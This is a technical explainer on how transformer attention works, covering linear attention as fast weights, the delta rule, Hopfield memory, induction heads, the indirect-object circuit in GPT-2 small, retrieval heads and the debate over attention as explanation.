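Because of the softmax, a head has to keep all its keys, since each attention weight depends on every score. If we remove it, along with the division by √d, the head's output for query q is the sum of the terms (kⱼ·q)vⱼ. If we treat the vectors as columns, each term equals (vⱼkⱼᵀ)q. The matrix vⱼkⱼᵀ is an outer product, whose entry in row a and column b is the a-th number of vⱼ times the b-th number of kⱼ. The query is the same in every term, so we can add up the matrices first:

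output = (v₁k₁ᵀ + … + vᵢkᵢᵀ)q = Wᵢq, where Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + vᵢkᵢᵀ

Each token adds the outer product of its value and key to the matrix W, and the head multiplies W by the query to look up a result. The program no longer needs the separate keys and values. If keys and values have 64 numbers each, W has 4,096 entries however long the text is.

For example, let the first token have key (1, 0) and value (3, 1), and the second token key (0, 1) and value (2, 4). With rows separated by semicolons, the two outer products are [3, 0; 1, 0] and [0, 2; 0, 4], and their sum is W = [3, 2; 1, 4]. The query (1, 0) returns the first column, (3, 1), and the query (0, 1) returns the second, (2, 4), which are exactly the stored values.

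*Linear Transformers Are Secretly Fast Weight Programmers* (Schlag, Irie and Schmidhuber, 2021) shows that, apart from normalisation, this is the same computation as in a design Schmidhuber published in 1991 and 1992. In that design, a "slow" network, trained by gradient descent, produces outer products that change the weights of a "fast" network as the input arrives. The matrix W therefore consists of fast weights, which the current input sets, while W_Q, W_K and W_V are slow weights. Earlier researchers had also stored pairs as outer products, but they chose the patterns themselves, whereas Schmidhuber's network learned what to use as keys and values.

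Training can fill a matrix in the same way. *Rethinking Associative Memory Mechanism in Induction Head* (2024) describes a simplified transformer with a single matrix in place of an MLP layer. The matrix is a sum of outer products, one for each pair of tokens, with the current token's embedding as the key and the next token's output vector as the value. Each product's coefficient is the logarithm of the probability that the next token follows the current one.

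Gradient descent produces such sums in any linear layer. Each training example changes the matrix by an outer product eₜxₜᵀ, where xₜ is the layer's input and eₜ is an error signal multiplied by the learning rate. After training, the output for a new input x is

Wx = W₀x + e₁(x₁·x) + e₂(x₂·x) + …

*The Dual Form of Neural Networks Revisited* shows that this is attention without a softmax, with the training inputs as keys and the error signals as values. In this linear case, a lookup in the weights uses the same algebra as a lookup in the text, but its key-value pairs come from the training data instead of the prompt.

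### Interference and the delta rule

The example worked because the two keys were at right angles. If the second key is (0.6, 0.8) instead, its dot product with the first key is 0.6, and reading with either key returns that key's value plus 0.6 times the other key's value. This mixing of stored pairs is called interference.

The delta rule, which Widrow and Hoff published in 1960, reduces it. Before storing a pair, the rule reads what the matrix already returns for the new key, and it then writes only the difference:

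Wᵢ = Wᵢ₋₁ + β(vᵢ − Wᵢ₋₁kᵢ)kᵢᵀ

In the version by Schlag and colleagues, the model computes β, a number between 0 and 1, from the current token. The example uses β = 1. After the first pair, the matrix returns 0.6 × (3, 1) = (1.8, 0.6) for the second key. The rule subtracts this from the second value, (2, 4), and stores the remainder, (0.2, 3.4).

| Second key | Rule | Read with first key (correct: 3, 1) | Read with second key (correct: 2, 4) |
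|---|---|---|---|
| (0, 1) | Addition | (3, 1) | (2, 4) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Addition | (4.2, 3.4) | (3.8, 4.6) |
| (0.6, 0.8) | Delta rule | (3.12, 3.04) | (2, 4) |

The newer pair is now exact, but writing it disturbed the older one, which is still wrong. The delta rule helps most when a text changes a value, as when Ana gets a new locker code. Suppose the second token has the same key as the first, (1, 0). Addition then returns the sum of the old and new values, (5, 5), while the delta rule returns the new value, (2, 4). Softmax attention would keep both entries and average them, unless position or something else in the keys distinguished them. *Fast weight programming and linear transformers* (2025) notes that storing the same pair again leaves the matrix unchanged under the delta rule, whereas addition would store it twice.

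Neither rule removes the limit on capacity. A space of 64 dimensions has room for only 64 keys at right angles, so any further key must overlap with some of them. Schlag and colleagues tested this by training models to store between 20 and 600 random key-value pairs and then return the value for a given key. With keys of 64 numbers and simple addition, errors began at about 60 pairs. Functions that expanded the keys to 128, 256 or 384 numbers raised the limit accordingly. Softmax attention did better than all of them, although training had trouble converging fully with more than 500 pairs.

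### The Hopfield reading

The theory of Hopfield networks helps explain why attention can hold more pairs with the softmax than without it. A Hopfield network, introduced by John Hopfield in 1982, is a memory that restores a stored pattern from a damaged version of it. The classical network stores its patterns as a sum of outer products, so they also interfere with one another. It can hold about 0.138 patterns per dimension with small errors, or about 9 patterns in 64 dimensions.

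Ramsauer, Schäfl and colleagues (2020), in *Hopfield Networks is All You Need*, defined a version with continuous numbers that keeps its patterns separate, as the columns of a matrix X. It replaces the current state ξ with

new ξ = X softmax(βXᵀξ)

If ξ is the query, the patterns are the keys and β is 1/√d, this is the attention formula, except that the result is an average of the keys. Multiplying the keys by another matrix gives the values.

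Ramsauer and colleagues prove that one update nearly recovers a stored pattern if its dot product with itself is well above its dot product with any other pattern. The error falls exponentially as this gap grows. The two overlapping keys in the last example have a gap of 1 − 0.6 = 0.4. When we use the first key as the query with β = 1, it gets a weight of only 0.60, and the output is (2.6, 2.2). With β = 10, its weight is 0.98 and the output is (2.98, 1.05), close to the correct (3, 1). A trained head can get the same effect by making its queries longer. Without the softmax, making the query ten times as long only multiplies both the correct part of the output and the error by ten.

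The number of random patterns that such a network can store grows exponentially with the dimension, but the guaranteed number can be small at low dimensions. In one example from Ramsauer and colleagues, their formula guarantees only about 11 patterns for 75 dimensions and a failure probability of 0.001. This is a lower bound, so the real capacity may be much higher.

Attention differs from retrieval in a Hopfield network in two ways. A Hopfield network can repeat its update until the state settles, but an attention layer performs the update once. A transformer also applies W_V directly to the representation, so the value need not depend on the key. *Modern Hopfield Networks with Continuous-Time Memories* (2025) states that the two match exactly for a single head whose projection matrices are identity matrices.

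When no pattern stands out, the update returns an average of many patterns. Ramsauer and colleagues looked for this in BERT, a 2018 language model whose tokens can attend in both directions. For each head, they counted how many tokens it took to reach 90% of the attention weight. For many heads in the lower layers, the count was typically more than half the tokens in the text. "Lookup" describes these heads poorly, even though they use the same formula.

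### How much can a memory of fixed size recall?

A matrix of fixed size can hold only a limited amount of text, whatever rule fills it. If W has 64 × 64 entries of 16 bits each, it holds 65,536 bits. A token chosen at random from GPT-2's vocabulary carries about 15.6 bits, so no method could recover more than about 4,200 such tokens from one matrix. The key-value cache avoids this limit by growing with the text. Ordinary text is far more predictable than random tokens, so experiments are needed to measure how much a fixed-size memory reduces performance in practice.

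Schlag and colleagues compared softmax attention with a fixed-size matrix on Wikipedia articles, using perplexity, a measure of how uncertain a model is about the next word (lower is better). When their smaller models read 256 words at a time, softmax attention scored 34.1, a matrix updated by simple addition 38.3 and one updated by the delta rule 35.5. They then let medium-sized models carry their matrices through whole articles. Perplexity was above 260 with addition and 29.4 with the delta rule. Transformer-XL, which keeps a cache of recent representations, scored 25.5 with a memory almost 50 times as large as the delta-rule model's, but 65.5 with a memory of the same size. Attention therefore predicted the next word better when it had much more memory, but the delta-rule matrix did much better when both had the same amount.

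Çakar and Pehlevan compared more recent designs on tasks that require exact recall. They attribute the weakness of fixed-size memories to interference between successive inputs, citing 2024 work by Jelassi and colleagues. Their own design also has a fixed-size memory, but it keeps exact keys and values for selected pieces of text and reads them with ordinary attention. A small network decides which pieces to drop.

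In one test, a model had to reproduce a marked passage from a text of 3,072 tokens. The new design scored 98.7% while keeping only 128 tokens in view. Always dropping the oldest piece scored 0%. Full attention scored 100%, as did Gated DeltaNet, which adds to the delta rule a gate that lets old content fade. Çakar and Pehlevan explain that the rest of the text was noise, which a fixed state need not store. On another task, which required following a chain of earlier occurrences through a random string, the new design matched a full transformer, but Gated DeltaNet, with a similar amount of memory to the new design, did not. The models were small, with at most 400 million parameters, and the designers of one of the competing models made the comparison.

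We conclude that a model with a fixed-size memory can recall a passage perfectly if it can identify early what it will need. Recall is harder when any part of a dense text may matter later. With a full cache, the model can wait until the query arrives to select what is relevant.

Several deployed models from 2025 and 2026, including some from the Qwen and Kimi teams, use Gated DeltaNet or a variant of it. Many combine it with full attention. Qwen3.8, for example, uses full attention in every fourth layer. It still keeps an exact entry for every token in those layers, and its cache grows about a quarter as fast as it would with full attention throughout. This design fits the evidence on recall, but it does not show how much recall the remaining attention layers provide.

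### Can a prompt act like a change in the weights?

Without the softmax, a text produces a weight matrix inside the attention layer. Dherin, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Learning without training*, show that the effect of a prompt is also equivalent to a change in the MLP layer that follows, even with the softmax in place. Let a be the attention layer's output at some token without the prompt, and a′ its output with the prompt. The MLP layer begins by multiplying this output by a matrix M. We want a change ΔM that makes the MLP layer treat a as if it were a′, so that (M + ΔM)a = Ma′. The smallest such change is

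ΔM = M(a′ − a)aᵀ / ‖a‖²

ΔM is an outer product, so its rank is one. For example, let M = [2, 0; 0, 3], a = (1, 0) and a′ = (1, 1). With the prompt, the MLP layer computes Ma′ = (2, 3). The formula gives ΔM = [0, 0; 3, 0], and (M + ΔM)a is also (2, 3).

The simple version assumes that a is not zero and that the layer has no residual connection. With a residual connection, the prompt's contribution also bypasses the MLP layer, and the output bias has to change to make up for it. Many current models have no such bias, so Goldwaser, Munn and colleagues (2025), in *Equivalence of Context and Parameter Updates in Modern Transformer Blocks*, adjust a scaling vector instead. They also extend the proof to models with many layers. They tested the method on versions of Google's Gemma 3 with 1 and 4 billion parameters. With altered parameters and no prompt, the models produced almost exactly the same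 logits as the original models did with the prompt. The method is unstable at low numerical precision, so Goldwaser and colleagues had to add a correction.

The equivalence has a large limitation, because ΔM depends on the token as well as the prompt. In the example, adding ΔM to M has no effect on a token whose attention output is (0, 1) without the prompt, even if the prompt should affect it. Goldwaser and colleagues had to recompute the altered parameters for every token they generated. Dherin and colleagues also tried to fit a single change that would work for all tokens. Its errors on new queries shrank as they fitted it to more examples, but they tested it only on a one-layer transformer that performs linear regression.

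Dherin and colleagues stress that the model never computes ΔM. The formula also holds when the parameters are untrained or a recurrent layer replaces attention, so it cannot explain why trained transformers learn well from prompts. We treat the formula as an exact description of a prompt's effect, and the experiments on Gemma as a check of the algebra. *A Simple Generalisation of the Implicit Dynamics of In-Context Learning* (2025) independently extends the formula and leaves the analysis of models trained on language to future work.

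A bolder claim is that in-context learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, is gradient descent inside the model. Its best support comes from linear regression. Von Oswald and colleagues constructed parameters with which one attention layer without a softmax performs exactly one step of gradient descent on the examples in the prompt, and *Transformers learn to implement preconditioned gradient descent for in-context learning* (2023) cites evidence that transformers trained on random regression problems learn to do something similar. Shen, Mishra and Khashabi (2023), in *Do pretrained Transformers Learn In-Context by Gradient Descent?*, object that this shows what a transformer can do after training on that very task, whereas language models learn from ordinary text. They add that over 99.99% of the entries in the constructed query and key matrices are zero, unlike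 in the language model LLaMA-7B. This objection seems weak to us, since a change of coordinates could fill in the zeros without changing what the layer computes. Their point about order is stronger. A gradient step on a whole batch of examples gives the same result in any order, but LLaMA-7B's predictions changed when they rearranged eight examples in the prompt. Its outputs also differed from those it gave after they trained it on the examples. Dherin and colleagues describe their own changes ΔM as steps of gradient descent, but they acknowledge that any sequence of changes can take that form with a suitable loss for each step. The claim therefore holds for some specially built or trained transformers but remains unproven for language models.

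## How does a model find a pattern that occurs only in the current text?

Some predictions depend on a sequence that no training text contained, such as an invented surname, a variable in a new program or Ana's locker code. In the simplest case, the sequence has already occurred once in the text and is now beginning again. Two attention heads in different layers can then find the earlier occurrence and raise the probability of the token that came next. Elhage and colleagues named the second head an induction head, by analogy with inductive reasoning, in which we infer that B will probably follow A again because it did before.

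### The induction circuit

The tokens in the text "lamp seven green of river lamp" are unrelated, but if the sequence is repeating, the next token is "seven". The two heads produce this prediction in three steps.

1. In an earlier layer, a previous-token head attends from each position to the one before it and copies information about that token forward. The representation of "seven" now includes the mark "preceded by lamp", that of "green" includes "preceded by seven", and so on.
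2. In a later layer, the induction head computes a query from the second "lamp" that matches the mark "preceded by lamp". Only "seven" has this mark, so it gets a high attention score.
3. The induction head's OV circuit copies whatever the head attends to, which raises the logit of "seven".

Once "seven" is in the text, the same steps lead to "green", so an induction head can reproduce a whole passage.

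The second step relies on K-composition. In the earlier notation, the previous-token head adds uⱼ = xⱼ₋₁W_OV to position j, so the term xᵢW_QKuⱼᵀ in the induction head's score compares the current token with the token before position j. For the induction head to detect a match, the largest entries of the table EW_QKW_OVᵀEᵀ must be on the diagonal. The example with random vectors showed that this is possible at rank 64.

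One ordinary attention layer cannot do this, because "seven" and the second "lamp" have nothing in common until an earlier head links them. *On the Emergence of Induction Heads for In-Context Learning* (2025) studies a very small model that has two attention layers with one head each and no MLP layers. It is trained to label an item using earlier item-label pairs.

A model can also reach the same result through Q-composition. An earlier head attends from the second "lamp" to the first and copies the first one's position. The induction head's query then shifts that position forward by one. *In-context Learning and Induction Heads* (Olsson, Elhage et al., 2022) reports evidence that GPT-2 uses this method.

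The softmax makes induction harder in long texts. If the matching position has a score of 6 and every other position has a score of 0, the match gets a weight of 0.99 in a text of six tokens but only 0.29 in a text of 1,000.

### Why random tokens are the test

On ordinary text, a head can appear to perform induction when it only copies plausible tokens, as the heads of one-layer models do. If "San Francisco" occurs twice, such a head may help predict the second "Francisco" because training has linked the two words. It could do this even if they had not been adjacent earlier in the text.

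Random tokens rule out this explanation. Suppose a program draws 50 tokens at random from GPT-2's vocabulary and then repeats them in the same order. Nothing can predict the first 50 better than chance, so a model's expected average loss on them is at least ln 50,257, or about 10.8 nats. The loss is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave to the correct token. In the second half, every token after the first is predictable, but only from the first half. Stored associations don't help, because the order of the tokens is unrelated to the training data.

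Olsson and colleagues define an induction head by its behaviour on a sequence of random tokens that is repeated once. The head must attend to the token that followed the earlier occurrence of the current token (prefix matching), and its output must raise the logit of the token it attends to (copying). A common score for prefix matching is the average attention weight that a head gives to the correct position across the repeated half. In eight small open models, *Reading Without a Reader* (2026) found that the best head in each scored between 0.87 and 0.98, where chance would give about 0.01.

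A high score shows that a head can perform induction, but not how often it does so. Oskin (2026), in *Retrofitting Unbounded Context onto Stock Language Models*, measured where all 1,024 heads of Mistral-7B attended while the model read passages from four novels. About 60% of the attention weight went to "sinks", such as the first token, which receive weight when a head has nothing useful to add. Of the remainder, only 3.4% went to the positions that induction would select, and half went to the current token and the 64 before it. This suggests that induction is a small part of what attention does on ordinary prose. However, attention weight is a poor measure of importance, since a head may matter a great deal on the few occasions when a phrase recurs.

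### The evidence of 2022

Olsson and colleagues proposed that induction heads, including some that match similar rather than identical tokens, might account for most in-context learning in large models. They measured in-context learning by how much lower a model's loss is at the 500th token of a text than at the 50th. Their evidence came from 34 models with up to 13 billion parameters, and from more than 50,000 experiments in which they removed a single head.

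The improvement came suddenly. Before about 2.5 billion training tokens, the difference in loss was below 0.15 nats. By 5 billion it had reached about 0.4 nats, so the model typically gave the correct token about 1.5 times as much probability at the 500th position as at the 50th. The difference then stayed near that level for the rest of training, in both small and large models. Induction heads formed in the same period, and the change was large enough to cause a visible bump in the overall loss curve. One-layer models did not form induction heads or show the sudden improvement.

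Individual predictions changed as expected from induction. On the first paragraph of *Harry Potter*, a model got better at predicting the last token of "The Dursleys", a phrase that recurs. It got worse at predicting the first "Mrs Potter", because "Dursley" had followed "Mrs" both times before.

Timing alone cannot establish the cause, because other kinds of composition could have formed in the same period. Apart from the experiments with a different dataset, all the models also saw the same training texts in the same order. Olsson and colleagues therefore changed the architecture so that each head could mix a token's key with the previous token's key. This replaces the previous-token head, so even one layer can perform induction. With this change, one-layer models acquired in-context learning, and two-layer models acquired it earlier than they had without it.

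The most direct evidence came from removing heads, or ablation. In small models without MLP layers, removing the induction heads eliminated nearly all the measured in-context learning. Removing other heads mostly increased it, apparently because the model became worse at predicting some tokens by other means, so the context helped it more. Olsson and colleagues did not ablate heads in the large models. They rated their best evidence as follows.

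| Claim about induction heads | Small models without MLP layers | Small models with MLP layers | Large models |
|---|---|---|---|
| They contribute to in-context learning | Strong, causal | Strong, causal | Medium, correlational and mechanistic |
| They account for most of it | Strong, causal | Medium, causal | Medium, correlational |

Later work includes some of the missing ablations. *A circuit for predicting hierarchical structure in-context in Large Language Models* (2025) removed all the induction heads from models that had to learn artificial token sequences from the prompt. Performance fell to chance in models with 0.5 and 1.5 billion parameters. A model with 3 billion became much worse but stayed above chance. Removing the same number of other heads made little difference.

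*Reading Without a Reader* removed only the best induction head of each model. This significantly reduced copying from the context in three small models but had little or no effect in the GPT-2 family, perhaps because other induction heads remained and could do the same work. Removing the MLP layer at the same depth did as much damage or more, but this result is hard to interpret because an entire MLP layer is a much larger part of the model than one head. *Mechanistic Data Attribution* (2026), which traces induction heads to the training examples that promote them, reported that some heads strengthened while others weakened in a model with 160 million parameters, whereas the heads in a model with 14 million mostly changed in the same direction.

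### Two meanings of in-context learning

People usually use "in-context learning" to mean few-shot learning, the ability to pick up a task from examples in the prompt, rather than the difference in loss between two positions. Yin and Steinhardt (2025) found in *Which Attention Heads Matter for In-Context Learning?* that different heads matter for few-shot learning than for the difference in loss.

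Researchers have compared induction heads with function-vector heads, which were found in earlier work on few-shot prompts. A function-vector head's output encodes the task, such as "give the capital of this country". To find these heads, researchers average each head's output over many prompts for one task. They then shuffle the answers in the examples, which makes the task hard to infer, and insert the average into the model. A head scores highly if inserting its average output raises the probability of the correct answer.

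Yin and Steinhardt compared the 2% of heads with the highest induction scores to the 2% with the highest function-vector scores in 12 models with 70 million to 7 billion parameters. The two groups had no heads in common in seven models and overlapped by 5 to 15% in the others. However, most heads in one group still scored far above average on the other measure, so removing induction heads also removes some of the heads that contribute to function vectors. Earlier ablations had not controlled for this.

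When Yin and Steinhardt removed induction heads but kept the top function-vector heads, few-shot accuracy in models above 1 billion parameters fell no more than when they removed random heads. Removing function-vector heads while keeping the top induction heads reduced accuracy much more, and the gap grew with model size. In the smallest model, the two kinds of head mattered about equally for few-shot accuracy. On the older measure, removing induction heads did more damage than removing function-vector heads in models above 345 million parameters, although the difference shrank with scale.

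These results do not challenge the induction circuit as an explanation of copying, but they undermine the proposal that it explains most in-context learning in large models, at least for few-shot learning. A few-shot task such as "Greece: Athens, China: Beijing, Egypt:" requires an answer that is not in the prompt, so the model has to combine a relation found in the text with a stored fact.

### When does training produce this ability?

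Copying from the context reduces the training loss when repetition within a text predicts the next token better than statistics across texts. Suppose a surname occurs in only one text in a million, but fifty times in that text. A stored link from "Mrs" to this surname would almost always be wrong, whereas an induction head could help predict most of the later occurrences. Chan and colleagues (2022) reported that in-context learning emerged under similar conditions, when the training data were bursty (the same item tended to recur within a sequence) and included many rare classes. If there are only a few common classes, a model can memorise the answer for each.

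Ordinary text contains a lot of repetition. In *In-Context Learning Beyond Copying*, Şahin, Feucht and colleagues (2025) found that 31.7% of the 41.7 billion tokens in their training data completed a pair of tokens that had already appeared in the same context window. They then trained a model with 1 billion parameters without counting its errors on those tokens, a method they call HAPAX. The model still read the repeated passages, but predicting those tokens correctly did not lower its training loss.

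After 5,000 training steps, an ordinary model predicted repeated random tokens with 93.7% accuracy, while the HAPAX model reached only 13.3%. A control model whose training ignored the same number of tokens, chosen at random, reached 93.5%. The drop therefore came from reducing the incentive to copy, not from having fewer training signals. The HAPAX model also developed fewer and weaker induction heads.

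A built-in copying component similarly reduces the number of induction heads a model forms. *Copy-Paste Language Models* (2026) added one to models with 1.7 billion parameters, and these formed only 4 induction heads, compared with 13 to 15 in ordinary models. The modified models still copied better than the ordinary ones.

Şahin and colleagues also tested whether a model has to learn copying before it can learn harder tasks. Yin and Steinhardt had found that many function-vector heads start as induction heads during training, but never the reverse, and had speculated that induction heads help function-vector heads develop. On 34 few-shot tasks whose answers generally can't be copied from the prompt, the HAPAX model scored 19.5% and the ordinary model 20.6%. In some of these tasks, the correct answer can still appear among the examples by chance. Without those cases, HAPAX scored 22.1% and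 the ordinary model 15.1%. Both models acquired the ability at about the same time.

This is good evidence that few-shot learning does not need the sudden appearance of strong induction heads. It doesn't show that few-shot learning can develop without any induction, because the HAPAX model's final accuracy on repeated random tokens was still about a third of the ordinary model's. The few-shot scores are also low, and the main comparison uses one training run per method, although Şahin and colleagues report two supplementary runs.

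In-context learning may also fade after it emerges. Singh and colleagues (2023) reported that models can come to rely on memorised answers if training continues long enough. Olsson and colleagues' measure showed no such decline in language models, but it would not detect a change in which heads produce in-context learning.

*From Copying to Composition* (2026) found a change of this kind in OLMo-2-7B, an open language model. The direct contribution of heads that favour copying an answer from the prompt peaked at 0.71 nats after 9 billion training tokens and fell below 0.10 by 336 billion. However, the copying heads still affected the model's output. In a separate test, disabling them had as large an effect after 168 billion tokens as after 1,049 billion. This looks more like a shift in which heads determine the answer than the loss of an ability.

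Induction heads also form at different points in training in different models, and other attention patterns form at different times from induction heads. *When Do Attention Circuits Form?* (2026) followed three models through training. In two of them, either induction heads or attention sinks took 10 to 20 times as many training tokens to appear as the other.

### A circuit for choosing the right name

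Induction continues a sequence that has occurred before. In "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model must instead choose the name that has occurred only once, "Mary". The weights cannot already contain this answer, because the same sentence works with any two names, and "John" would be correct if Mary were giving the drink.

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small does this, using sentences built from 15 templates with random names, places and objects. The model gave the correct name a higher logit than the other name in 99.3% of cases, with an average difference of 3.56. Wang and colleagues traced most of this difference to 26 attention heads of seven types.

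| Head type | Active at | Attends mainly to | Effect |
|---|---|---|---|
| Previous-token | "went" | First "John" | Marks "went" as preceded by "John" |
| Duplicate-token | Second "John" | First "John" | Signals that the name is a repeat and where it first stood |
| Induction | Second "John" | "went" | Gives the same signal by another route |
| S-inhibition | Final "to" | Second "John" | Turns the attention of the name-mover heads away from "John" |
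| Name-mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Raises the logit of "Mary" |
| Negative name-mover | Final "to" | "Mary" | Lowers the logit of "Mary" |
| Backup name-mover | Final "to" | Varies | Replaces the name-mover heads if they are missing |

The first three types detect the repetition at the second "John". The S-inhibition heads (S stands for subject) bring this information to the end of the sentence and add it to the queries of the name-mover heads. The name-mover heads would otherwise attend to both names, but now they attend mainly to "Mary" and copy it. The circuit contains all three kinds of composition, since the induction heads use changed keys, the S-inhibition heads use changed values, and the name-mover heads use changed queries.

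Wang and colleagues found the heads by working backwards from the output with a method they call path patching. They ran the model on a second sentence, with three unrelated names in place of Mary, John and John. They then inserted one head's output from this run into the original run, but only along the path they wanted to test. If the difference between the two logits fell, the path mattered. After finding the name-mover heads this way, they searched for the heads that influenced the name-movers' queries, and continued back to the early layers.

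"Interpretability in the Wild" tested whether the name-mover heads copy names by multiplying the representations of name tokens from an early layer by each head's OV circuit and then by the unembedding matrix. The original name was among the top five tokens in over 95% of cases, compared with under 20% for an average head.

They also separated two kinds of information that could make the name-mover heads avoid "John", the name itself and its position. Changing the position in the output of the duplicate-token and induction heads had at least 88% of the effect of disrupting the S-inhibition heads. Changing the name but keeping the position had less than 8% of that effect. These heads therefore mostly pass on a pointer to an earlier place in the text, which has no fixed meaning outside that text. Induction heads got their name from their role in predicting a token, but here their output helps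 locate one.

If the circuit selects the name that has not been repeated, then repeating both names should cause more errors. Wang and colleagues tested this by adding a sentence, such as "Mary had a good day", before the one about the gift. The model then gave the wrong name a higher probability than the right one in 23.4% of cases, up from 0.7%. When the added sentence repeated "John" instead, the figure was 0.4%.

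The evidence that the circuit is the whole mechanism is weaker. When Wang and colleagues replaced every head outside the circuit with its average output, the logit difference was still 87% of its normal size. But a simpler circuit without the backup and negative heads came even closer to the full model, so a high score on this test does not show that a circuit is complete. Removing all the name-mover heads reduced the logit difference by only 5%, because backup heads that had contributed little before took their place. A search for combinations of heads whose removal would affect the circuit and the full model differently found gaps of up to 3.09, almost as large as the original logit difference of 3.56.

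The account also leaves out the MLP layers. Removing any one of them except the first did little harm, but the model could not perform the task when all the later ones were removed together. In a preliminary analysis of GPT-2 medium, some of the heads with a direct effect on the output did not attend to the two names, so the larger model may use a more complicated method.

*Reading Task Failure Off the Activations* (2026) uses a different measure of performance and gives GPT-2 small a lower accuracy on the task, 79.7%. The 99.3% figure is based on comparing only the two names, so an answer counts as correct even when the model gives some other word the highest probability. A complete explanation would have to cover those failures too. The circuit is best understood as a well-tested account of how GPT-2 small chooses between two names in sentences of a particular form.

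### Retrieval heads in long texts

To find the heads that bring distant information in a long document to the current position, researchers usually use the needle-in-a-haystack test, which hides a short statement (the needle) in a long irrelevant text and asks a question about it. *Query-Focused Retrieval Heads Improve Long-Context Reasoning and Re-ranking* (Zhang, Yin and colleagues, 2025) describes the original scoring method, by Wu and colleagues. A head counts as copying a token if its highest attention weight falls on that token in the needle while the model is generating the same token. The head's retrieval score is the fraction of the needle that it copies. By this standard, fewer than 5% of a model's heads are retrieval heads.

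The heads identified depend on the score used to rank them. Zhang and colleagues instead scored each head by how much attention it gives to the relevant passage while the model reads a question, using realistic questions about long texts. In Llama-3.1-8B, only 8 of their top 32 heads were also among the top 32 by the copying score. Removing their 32 heads almost eliminated the model's ability to find the needle. Removing the top 32 by the copying score did much less damage, which is surprising because those heads had been selected on the needle task itself. A head can apparently help to find a passage without copying its words.

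Heads that read distant text tend to be in the middle layers. Oskin identified 16 heads in Mistral-7B whose attention to earlier occurrences of the current word best predicted the next one. He selected them twice, on different halves of the four novels, and 13 heads were selected both times, all in layers 15 to 22. The heads did more than find the longest matching passage, since a simple rule that did just that chose the same earlier occurrence only about half the time.

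All these scores average over many texts. In *Retrieval Heads are Dynamic*, Lin, Li and colleagues (2026) scored heads separately for each generated token and found that the active set changes constantly. In Llama-3.1-8B, an average of 13 heads copied from the needle at each step, with a standard deviation of almost 8, and 238 of the 1,024 heads did so at least once. On average, only 28% of the heads active at either of two consecutive steps were active at both.

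Lin and colleagues then ran each generation step twice, and on the second run they masked the heads that had copied the token on the first. This harmed retrieval far more than masking the same average number of heads from a fixed list. The comparison somewhat favours their method, because they chose the heads after seeing which ones had copied the correct token. Their score is also binary, so a head drops out of the active set if it gives a neighbouring token even a slightly higher attention weight.

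They further argue that the active heads do not simply rotate within a larger fixed group, because the overlap falls when they extend the fixed list from 20 heads to 100, but the overlap they report is evidence that the heads do rotate within such a group. They measure overlap as the number of heads in both sets divided by the number in at least one. With 13 active heads and a list of 100, this cannot exceed 0.13 even if every active head is on the list, and the reported value is 0.124. If the averages of 13 and 0.124 cover the same steps, at least 95% of the heads active at a typical step came from the top 100.

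This helps reconcile the finding with Zhou, Li and colleagues (2026), who in *Full Attention Strikes Back* call retrieval behaviour "highly stable and largely input-agnostic". They treat 15% of heads as retrieval heads and select them using a single long text. In Llama-3.1-8B, that would be about 154 heads, more than enough to include the group that most of the active heads come from. Training appears to fix which heads can retrieve, and the text determines which of them do so at a given step.

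The text also determines how widely a retrieval head spreads its attention. In one example from Zhou and colleagues, the word "Galápagos" in a long passage drew attention to so many related tokens that it took about 8,000 to account for 90% of the attention weight. In a needle test, two tokens accounted for 96.6%.

A model can find the right place in a text and still give it too little attention. In *DYSCO*, Ye, Zhang and colleagues (2026) gave Qwen3-8B a list of connections between points and asked it to follow a path from one point to another. As the list grew to 32,000 tokens, accuracy at a single step fell from over 90% to about 20%. At most steps, the retrieval heads still ranked the correct connection among the top 5%, but the weight they gave it fell sharply. This is the dilution that the softmax causes when the text grows longer but a matching score stays the same. They then used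 the retrieval heads to identify relevant tokens at each step and increased the attention every head gave them. Without further training, this improved results by up to a relative 25% on two benchmarks with texts of 128,000 tokens.

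## Why does a head attend where it does?

An attention pattern shows where a head attended in a particular text, but not why or with what effect. The effect depends on the OV circuit, so a head can give most of its attention to one token and still add almost nothing to the residual stream, as often happens when the first token serves as a sink. To explain why a head attended where it did, researchers have to find which properties of the two positions made the attention score high or low. Wang and colleagues did this by experiment for a few heads in GPT-2 small. Newer methods calculate these properties from the parameters and the representations.

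### Attention weights as explanations

Before transformers became standard, researchers often highlighted the words with the highest attention weights and presented them as the reasons for a model's prediction. Jain and Wallace (2019), in *Attention is not Explanation*, tested this practice on recurrent networks with a single attention layer. They argued that if the weights explain a prediction, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and changing the weights should change the prediction.

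Jain and Wallace found that neither condition held reliably. They ranked the words of each text by attention weight and by how much a small change to the word changed the output. They compared the two rankings using Kendall's tau, which is 1 for identical rankings and around 0 for unrelated ones. The average was 0.37 for film reviews and about 0.1 for newsgroup posts about hockey and baseball. They could also replace a text's attention weights with very different ones and get nearly the same output. In one negative review, the replacement moved the largest weight from "waste" to "was".

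One of their comparisons suggests a cause. When they replaced the recurrent network with one that processes each word separately, the average for film reviews rose to about 0.65. A recurrent network mixes information from neighbouring words into every vector, so a high weight on a position need not mean that the word there matters. Transformers have the same problem from the second layer on.

Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that Jain and Wallace had altered the attention weights for each text separately, without finding a model that would produce such weights. They also argued that a second possible explanation does not make the first one wrong. On some of the tasks, the attention layer hardly mattered, so changing its weights there provides little evidence about attention in general. For news articles, for example, giving all words equal weight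 lowered the F1 score, which combines precision and recall, only from 0.964 to 0.960.

They then gave the trained weights to a simpler network that processed each word without its context. On a task about diagnosing diabetes from hospital records, this network scored 0.753 with the trained weights, 0.404 with equal weights, and 0.503 with weights from a second model, which they had trained to attend differently while making similar predictions. The original weights therefore carried information about which words mattered. On a similar task about anaemia, however, the second model's weights did just as well as the original ones.

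*The elephant in the interpretability room* (2020) points out that this debate mostly concerned simple classifiers with one attention mechanism. A transformer has many heads in many layers, so even a perfectly reliable attention pattern would describe only one small step. Both sides also studied how the attention weights affected the output without investigating what had produced the weights.

### What a frozen pattern leaves out

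The much more detailed method in *Circuit Tracing* had the same gap. The paper introduced attribution graphs, which show how the features active on one prompt contribute to one another and to the output. The method replaces the MLP layers with transcoders, networks that imitate an MLP layer using a large set of features, few of which are active at once. It also freezes the attention patterns at the values the model computed for the prompt, so the contributions between features add up, as they do in a one-layer attention-only model with constant patterns.

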